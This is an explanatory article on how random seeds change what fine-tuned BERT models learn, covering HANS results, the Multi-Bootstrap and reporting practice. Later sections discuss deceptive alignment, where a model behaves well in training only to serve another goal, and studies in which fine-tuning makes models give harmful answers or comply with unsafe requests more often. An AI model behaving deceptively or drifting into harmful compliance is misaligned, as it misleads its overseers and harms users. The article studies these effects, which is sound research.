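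Their main conclusion, that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI does worse than chance on these examples, has held up for the fine-tuning procedure in general. Mean accuracy across runs is 28%, and only about 3% of runs should score above chance, which is 50%. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, accuracy on the category rose from 16% to 100%. This 84-point gain is too large to attribute to the choice of seed, since it is five times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs.

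A smaller comparison in the same paper is less informative. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen also trained BERT on a version of MNLI with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into one label. This model scored 4% on the category, and they describe the two versions' results as similar. The seed alone would produce a gap at least as large as the 12 points between the two versions about 48% of the time, so merging the labels might have had no effect on accuracy in this category, or might have moderately raised or lowered it.

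The second case is a claim that a method works. In *Symmetric Regularization based BERT for Pair-wise Semantic Reasoning*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) changed the pretraining task in which BERT predicts whether one passage follows another, so that the model must also identify when the second passage came before the first. They argue that this forces the model to learn the roles of the people and things in a sentence. On HANS, they report a gain of 20 points over ordinary BERT on examples with swapped subjects and objects, and a relative gain of 160% on all non-entailed lexical overlap examples.

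Xu and colleagues averaged five runs for their results on GLUE, a collection of standard language tasks. They report neither the number of runs nor the spread for HANS. Accuracy on the HANS subcase with swapped subjects and objects has a standard deviation of 17 points in plain BERT, so two single runs would differ by 20 points or more about 40% of the time. Two five-run averages would differ by that much about 6% of the time. Both percentages are rough, because many runs score near zero on this subcase and the distribution is skewed.

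More fine-tuning runs would not fully settle whether the method caused an improvement. The method changes the pretraining, so the new model also has its own pretraining seed, and the paper describes no repeated pretraining. An improvement could come from the new task or from a pretraining seed that happened to produce a better checkpoint.

The relative gain is also hard to interpret without the baseline score. A gain of 160% takes a model from 16% to 42%, or from 28% to 73%. Between the worst and best of the 100 plain BERT runs, which scored 5% and 55%, the relative gain is 1,000%. The method of Xu and colleagues may well improve BERT, but their HANS results are weak evidence that it does. (They withdrew the paper from the ACL 2020 conference, without saying why.)

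Reporting scores from a single run was common. Zhou and colleagues list several methods for improving challenge-set scores and note that nobody had examined whether the gains were stable. In Steven Bethard's 2022 survey of 85 language processing papers, cited by Zhou, Savova and Wang, more than half of the papers used seeds in ways he considered risky, and 24 used a single fixed seed.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

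Researchers with several runs need to account for error from both the sample of seeds and the sample of test examples. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly resampling the data already collected. Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap to resample seeds and test examples together.

It starts from a table with a row for each seed and a column for each test example, where each cell is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The procedure has four steps:

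1. Draw as many seeds as there are rows, with replacement, so that some seeds appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw as many test examples as there are columns, in the same way.
3. Average the cells where the chosen rows and columns meet.
4. Repeat the first three steps, for example 1,000 times.

The spread of these 1,000 averages estimates the error in the original average. If each pretraining seed has several fine-tuning runs, the method averages them within each seed. Sellam and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes accurate as the numbers of seeds and examples grow.

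Researchers can compare two methods with a paired or an unpaired design. In a paired design, both methods start from the same pretrained checkpoints, and each draw uses the same seeds and examples for both. In an unpaired design, each method has its own checkpoints, so the seeds are drawn separately for each method and only the examples are the same. The p-value for an improvement is the fraction of draws in which the new method does worse.

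The following scores are invented to show the difference (in per cent).

| Checkpoint | Baseline | New method | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 28 | 8 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| C | 46 | 52 | 6 |

The average gain is 8 points. In a paired design, a draw of A, A and C gives a gain of 7.3 points, and no draw gives less than 6. If the six scores came from six unrelated checkpoints, a draw could combine 28, 28 and 52 for the new method (average 36) with 30, 46 and 46 for the baseline (average 40.7), making the new method look 4.7 points worse. Of the 729 combinations, 126 give a negative gain, so the p-value is 0.17, compared with zero in the paired design. Pairing helps because it removes the differences between checkpoints, which are much larger here than the effect of the method. The example keeps the test examples fixed for simplicity, and three checkpoints are too few for a real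 test.

When a baseline has only one published score, Sellam and colleagues recommend treating that score as fixed and reporting where it falls in the distribution of the new method's scores. They advise caution with such comparisons because the baseline's own variation is unknown.

"The MultiBERTs: BERT Reproductions for Robustness Analysis" uses paired and unpaired designs to test whether counterfactual data augmentation, which trains a model on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, reduces gender stereotypes in pronoun resolution across 60 occupations. The paired design came first, with each of 25 BERT checkpoints receiving extra pretraining on the augmented text. The average correlation between the checkpoints' gender bias and employment statistics fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001, paired test). Correlations for single checkpoints ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before the extra pretraining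 and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it, so comparing two unrelated checkpoints could have shown an increase instead.

They then pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text. The average correlation was 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models that had only the extra training. (The second figure differs slightly from 0.261 because the draws were different.) The difference was not significant in an unpaired test (p = 0.132). The p-value was 0.005 when they redrew only the seeds and 0.053 when they redrew only the occupations, so leaving out either source of error would have made the result look more certain than it was.

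The uncertainty estimate for the correlation came from resampling the 60 occupations rather than the 720 test sentences built from them. HANS involves a similar choice. Resampling individual examples measures uncertainty about new sentences from the same templates. A claim about English syntax more broadly would need an estimate of uncertainty across constructions, but each HANS category has only five non-entailed subcases to resample.

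### What to report besides the mean

Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the independent and covariance parts of the variance separately, alongside the mean and the total variance. The split indicates how to get a more reliable score. Researchers need more runs when covariance makes up most of the variance, as on HANS, while a bigger test set would help when the independent part is larger, as on the natural part of EQUATE. Anyone can calculate both parts from each run's answers, so publishing those answers is more useful than publishing the averages.

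On other tasks, as on MNLI, accuracy can stay stable across seeds while individual answers change. Zhou, Savova and Wang fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks, leaving out MNLI because they could not reproduce the published setup. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. Pairs of runs agreed on an average of 94.78% of the questions, so they disagreed on about one in nineteen.

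They also report how often two runs are both right, and they use this measure in their main example of hidden disagreement. On the paraphrase task MRPC, they give an average accuracy of 90.34% but say that two runs are both right on only 52.33% of examples. These figures can't both be correct, because two runs that each get about 10% of the examples wrong must both be right on at least 80%. The BoolQ figures are consistent with one another and also show hidden disagreement, though much less of it.

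Researchers can also measure the seed's effect before they interpret any comparison. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, from a company that fine-tunes models to reason in Greek, describes how the team measured this effect only after comparing several datasets and training recipes. It retrained one configuration with different seeds. The three scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the team withdrew five conclusions it had already written down.

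The team had been allowing only for sampling error, which it puts at ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions, and it describes training variance as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the matching margin for seed variance is ±8.6 points, about 2.5 times as large. But three runs give a very imprecise estimate, with a 95% interval for the standard deviation of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even the low end of that interval would give a margin of ±4.5 points, still larger than the sampling error.

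Other measurements from the same three runs varied much less. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and their median reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words. A noise estimate therefore applies to one measurement and not to the model in general.

### The cost of repeated runs

One objection to these recommendations is that most researchers can't run each method 23 times. The Greek project reports that, for a 90% chance of detecting its largest difference (6.3 points), it would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe, and about 40 for a difference of 3.2 points. Both were more than it could run.

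The compute required depends heavily on which stage researchers repeat. Sellam and colleagues estimate that each of their pretraining runs took 1,728 TPU-hours. All the fine-tuning for one checkpoint took about 208 GPU-hours and 8 TPU-hours, including a search over learning rates and five repeats on each of several tasks. Hours on different chips aren't directly comparable, but repeating the fine-tuning of a BERT-sized model clearly takes much less compute than repeating its pretraining. Researchers who need several pretraining seeds can often use published checkpoints, such as the 25 MultiBERTs.

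A few runs are much better than one. If a recipe's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points across seeds, three runs will span at least 10 points about 83% of the time, so even three runs usually reveal serious instability. Detecting a large gain also takes few runs, as the table of sample sizes shows.

Researchers can also reuse runs they made for other purposes. The Greek project had trained 15 models with various data and settings, some with a second phase of training on ordinary instructions and some without. The two groups differed in accuracy by 6.9 points (p = 0.0008). This was the project's only accuracy effect that held up, although it is smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds.

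For the largest models, even a second run may be too expensive. Researchers can still publish the result as a claim about the model they trained, but a limited budget doesn't make one run stronger evidence for a broader claim.

### Testing the deployed model directly

A second objection is that users interact with one trained model, not with the training procedure. A company can test the exact weights it plans to release, so how other seeds would have performed may not matter.

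A developer who trains ten BERT models and keeps the one with the best HANS score gets a better model for the constructions that HANS tests. Choosing the best run is sensible when the aim is to obtain one good model, but it misleads readers when researchers use that run to report a method's performance. The developer should then confirm the choice on fresh examples, especially for tests where most of the variation is independent noise.

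A paper that reports high robustness for one model gives little assurance to a developer who trains another model with the same recipe. Even if the paper's score is accurate, the developer's run will use a different seed, which can change challenge-set accuracy.

The same problem arises whenever the developer retrains. Suppose the best of ten BERT runs scores 46% on the non-entailed lexical overlap examples, and the developer later repeats the fine-tuning once with a new seed. The new model's expected score is 28%, the average for the recipe, and the developer probably couldn't detect the drop from its MNLI accuracy. Each retrained model therefore needs its own challenge tests before release.

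## What the variance implies for predicting how a learned behaviour generalises

A developer can run challenge tests only for failures that somebody has thought of. For all other inputs, the developer has to predict a model's behaviour from how it handles familiar ones. The BERT experiments suggest that such predictions can go wrong, by an argument in four steps:

1. The training data leave some cases undecided.
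2. Several rules therefore fit the data equally well.
3. The seed helps to determine which of these rules a run learns.
4. Good behaviour on familiar inputs therefore does not identify the rule.

### How well the evidence supports each step

The MNLI training set contains some pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, so "undecided" is too strong a word for it. But these pairs are so rare that a model can ignore them and still fit the training set almost as well.

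The rules also fit MNLI about equally well, but not exactly. The 12 runs in the smaller of Juneja and colleagues' two clusters scored half a point lower on MNLI than the rest. The heuristic even gives the wrong answer on a few ordinary MNLI examples. McCoy and colleagues quote one in which a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, and the hypothesis swaps the two names. All 100 runs got it wrong, so it can't separate better runs from worse ones.

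The evidence for the seed's influence is direct, because nothing else differed between the 100 runs. However, when the training data fit more than one rule, the seed affects which rule the model learns only if training does not strongly favour one of them. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gives the example of a classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. Either colour or shape would separate the two classes, but testing with the colours swapped shows that the model always learns colour.

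The last step holds if ordinary test scores are the only evidence. D'Amour and colleagues found almost no correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy in BERT-large. A developer who can inspect the weights may learn more, because the MNLI loss has a ridge between the two clusters.

The argument also assumes that each run learned one rule. Most HANS scores are spread out rather than clustered near 0% and 100%, so many runs may use the same cues but weigh them differently. In either case, we can predict from the 100 runs that the next one will probably score between 4% and 52% on the non-entailed lexical overlap examples. This is a reasonable forecast for the fine-tuning recipe, but the range is too wide for predicting much about the individual model.

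### When the outcome depends on the seed

Fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed may all generalise well, all fail, or vary widely. The original BERT runs varied widely on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. After Min and colleagues added 405 swapped sentences to the training data, almost every answer was right, so another run would almost certainly succeed. All the original runs failed on non-entailed passives. Another seed would almost certainly fail as well, so a developer who wants a better result has to change the training recipe. The seed decides the outcome only when runs vary widely, and a forecast then has to be a range or a probability.

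Consistently high scores do not always mean that the runs learned the right rule. All 100 runs scored at least 99% on entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" followed by "The tourists supported the authors." They did so because they answered "entailment" for almost every passive, which also made them fail the non-entailed ones. A developer who had tested only entailed passives would have predicted success on both kinds.

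A few runs are often not enough to tell whether a recipe is consistent. If k runs all behave the same way, the share of seeds that would behave differently could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

When every fine-tuning run generalises the same way, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of seeds that would generalise differently is 78% for two runs, 45% for five, 26% for ten and 3% for a hundred. Researchers may only be able to afford two runs with a large model, and two matching runs rule out very little.

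### Whether success on one challenge set predicts success on another

A developer might hope that a run that does well on HANS will also do well on other unfamiliar inputs. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, 2025) tested a version of this idea on eight NLI datasets. They fine-tuned four sizes of OPT, from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and three sizes of OLMo2, from 7 to 32 billion. OLMo2 is newer than any model in the HANS experiments above. Each model was fine-tuned on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, and the other seven datasets were used as out-of-distribution tests.

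Scores on different tests tend to rise together simply because a model gets better at the task as it trains. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues fitted a curve f for each test d that predicts a checkpoint's score from its in-distribution score. They then took the difference between the actual and predicted scores,

e_d = s_d − f_d(s_in)

and correlated these differences between pairs of tests across checkpoints. For example, if checkpoints that score 90% on MNLI usually score 55% on HANS, one that scores 60% on HANS has a difference of +5. A positive correlation means that checkpoints that do better than expected on one test also tend to do better than expected on the other.

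Correlations between tests followed no general pattern. Scores on the same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations did not become stronger in larger models. A model with good average performance could also fail a specific test. OPT-30B trained on SNLI, for instance, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%.

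These correlations compare checkpoints within training runs, so they don't directly show whether a seed that does well on one test also does well on another. D'Amour and colleagues did compare finished runs, and the correlations between HANS and the stress tests were also weak. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often a proof can guarantee that small changes to an image won't change a classifier's answer. For models trained on handwritten digits, the correlation across seeds between two test sets was at least 0.966. For models trained on the Mars Frost dataset, it was as low as 0.311. How well a seed's result on one test set predicts its result on another may therefore depend on the task.

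Boglioni and colleagues also report the spread over three runs. After training on 128 SNLI examples, OPT-30B scored 96.1 ± 0.1% on SNLI and 58.8 ± 5.6% on HANS, while OLMo2-32B scored 98.0 ± 0.1% and 66.7 ± 2.7%. As with the much smaller BERT, accuracy varied more on HANS than on the in-distribution test, though three runs give only a rough estimate and 128 examples are far fewer than BERT was trained on. When OLMo2-32B was trained on MNLI, its in-distribution accuracy also varied widely (87.4 ± 12.0%), so the bad runs would have shown up on an ordinary test.

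Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets during pretraining. They also tested only NLI, so other tasks might show clearer patterns.

### The debate about path dependence

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have discussed the BERT runs as evidence about path dependence. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If it is high, small changes in training can greatly change how the final model generalises, whereas if it is low, similar training processes produce much the same model, whatever happens early on.

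Hubinger's talk applies the distinction to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. Such a model would look the same in training as one that had the intended goals. To predict which of the two a developer will get, we therefore need to know which solutions training tends to favour and whether that depends on the path training takes.

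Hubinger cites the 100 BERT runs as evidence for high path dependence, along with reinforcement learning experiments in which the same setup sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. As evidence for low path dependence, he cites grokking, where a network trained on arithmetic performs poorly on new problems for a long time and then settles on an exact algorithm. He also cites work by Mingard and others, which found that gradient descent reaches particular solutions with similar probabilities to drawing random weights and keeping only networks that perform well. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possible.

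The BERT runs show that training can end in different places, but they don't show that early events decide where. Runs would also end in different places if they drifted randomly throughout training in directions that hardly affect the loss. Better evidence that early training matters comes from other tasks, where Kwok and colleagues found that noise added earlier in fine-tuning led to higher ridges between runs. BERT runs might converge if they trained for much longer than three epochs, as grokking might suggest.

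Hebbar and Hubinger do not cite the BERT runs in their post, and they are mostly agnostic about which view is right. They divide path dependence into eight properties and suspect, but have not shown, that these tend to occur together. BERT fine-tuning provides evidence on five of them.

| Property | Evidence from BERT |
| --- | --- |
| Final models vary across seeds | Little on MNLI, a lot on parts of HANS |
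| Small changes in setup matter | Mean HANS accuracy was 15 points higher with one training program than with another |
| Models fall into distinct clusters | There are two, but they explain only about 29% of the variance on non-entailed lexical overlap |
| Clusters are stable during training | On Quora question pairs, runs near a cluster's centre stayed there, while some near the boundary drifted |
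| The model midway through training predicts the final one | HANS accuracy fluctuates between checkpoints |

Hebbar and Hubinger note that if path dependence were a single scale, greater variation between seeds would go with greater consistency within each run. Where runs with different seeds end up far apart, a check midway through a run should then be a good guide to how that run will finish. But BERT's accuracy on HANS varied between seeds and also fluctuated within runs, so high variance across seeds does not guarantee that early safety checks will be reliable.

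Commenters on the post disagreed about how common path dependence is. One pointed out that induction heads, components that help a language model continue repeated patterns, form at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes. Another thought that some training processes are path dependent and others aren't, so it would be a mistake to ask whether training in general is. A third offered to bet that most current architectures have essentially no path dependence, because training results replicate so well.

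In reply to the offer of a bet, another commenter described a small network trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights and then without it. The network learned a different boundary between its two classes than a network trained entirely without the penalty, and this boundary lasted for at least 5,000 steps. The person who offered the bet agreed that a deliberate intervention could have this effect, but did not count it as path dependence if ordinary random variation almost never produced it. The BERT experiment is relevant even under this narrower definition, because it tested ordinary random variation.

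One commenter cited the BERT runs to suggest that path dependence is low for the loss and moderate to high for specific behaviours. This fits the BERT evidence better than a claim that path dependence is generally high or generally low. Another commenter expected most safety-relevant path dependence in future systems to come from models influencing their own training data, as they do in reinforcement learning. BERT's fine-tuning data are fixed, so these experiments can't measure that effect. In *Sticky goals*, Hubinger later proposed an experiment on the high path-dependence case, in which a model acquires an approximate version of the intended goals before it learns much about the training process.

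### Seeds in safety-relevant fine-tuning

Recent work on emergent misalignment tests more closely whether seeds affect safety. Emergent misalignment is when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. For comparison, they also trained each model on secure code, then scored both versions' answers from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored for the five models with a statistically significant effect on at least one seed.

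| Model | Parameters (billions) | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The effect was significant on both seeds for two models, on one seed for three, and on neither seed for the other seven. But two seeds can't reliably sort models into these groups. If half of all runs of some model became misaligned, two runs would both be misaligned a quarter of the time and both be unaffected another quarter. A significant result on only one seed is also weak evidence that the two runs differ, because both effects could lie close to the significance threshold.

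Seed 200 had the larger effect in all five models. If the two seeds were equally likely to have the larger effect in each model, the same seed would have it in all five only one time in 16. If the seed put the training examples in the same order for every model, that order might be part of the reason.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early could avoid the misalignment while keeping most of the coding skill, but the right stopping point can depend on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who used the first seed's stopping point for the second would have stopped too late.

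In other experiments, the direction of the change was more consistent across seeds. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They measured how often the models complied with 440 unsafe requests. The widest range across seeds was 73% to 82%, and randomness in generating the answers may have contributed to it. But in every case, the fine-tuned model complied substantially more often than the original. One run would have been enough to predict that safety would get worse, but not exactly how much.

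Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for training paths that would avoid emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They then looked for pairs of runs where one had a lower training loss and clearly better alignment than the other. The largest alignment gap in such pairs shrank as they tested on more questions, so they found no sign of a better solution at a similar loss. This is evidence against path dependence in one setup, although changing the schedule is not the same as changing the seed.

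How much the seed matters also depends on the stage of training and on what researchers measure. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that models' refusal patterns across harmful prompts correlated at 0.984 when only the post-training seed differed, and at 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed.

Small changes to the data can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models by fine-tuning, and found that the results were highly sensitive to superficial features of the datasets. Much of the apparent speed of realignment disappeared when they controlled for response length. Repeating a run with new seeds would not reveal this kind of problem, because every run would use the same data.

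A single misalignment score can hide differences, much as an overall HANS score does. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different patterns of behaviour. Two seeds with the same overall score might therefore differ in ways that matter for safety, so studies of seed variance should report each behaviour separately.

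### Objections and the evidence they need

One objection is that HANS magnifies trivial differences between runs, because its templates repeat the same few constructions. To establish this, researchers would have to show that high-scoring and low-scoring runs behave alike on naturally written sentence pairs that contradict the heuristic. With 300 such pairs, the standard error of each run's accuracy would be under 3 points. At the rate they occur in MNLI's training set, collecting 300 would take about 450,000 new examples, so researchers would probably have to search for them or commission them.

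Another objection is that the problem comes from MNLI, which has very few counterexamples to the heuristic. The effect of adding 405 swapped pairs supports this for one construction, but Min and colleagues knew which construction to add. A stronger case would need a dataset that makes runs do consistently well on constructions its creators did not have in mind.

BERT-base is also a small model by current standards. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. But they tested no model above 410 million parameters, and they used only ordinary text, where BERT runs also look alike. The two DeepSeek-V3.1 runs suggest that the size of a safety effect may still vary at 671 billion parameters.

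To show that scale solves the problem, researchers would need to fine-tune a current large model on the same data with at least ten seeds and find little spread on a challenge set. The average score should be well away from 0% and 100%, because scores near either extreme can't vary much. They would also need to repeat the pretraining, or limit their conclusion to fine-tuning.

The most general objection is that broader training will settle which rule a model learns. In an example from Hubinger's talk, an agent learned to run to the right-hand edge of a video game level instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at that edge during training. Moving the coin would remove the ambiguity. Hubinger expects sufficiently varied training to resolve many such cases, but argues that it would not separate a deceptive model from an aligned one, because both would do what the training rewards.

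Evidence for this objection would have to come from tests designed after the training data are fixed. High average scores on such tests, with little spread across seeds, would suggest that training had determined the model's behaviour beyond the cases it covered. Low spread alone would not be enough, since Qin and colleagues found that varied data can also make runs agree on the wrong rule. Min and colleagues' experiment is a small test of this kind, because none of the pairs they added was designed to teach passives. Mean accuracy on non-entailed passives rose but stayed below 30%.
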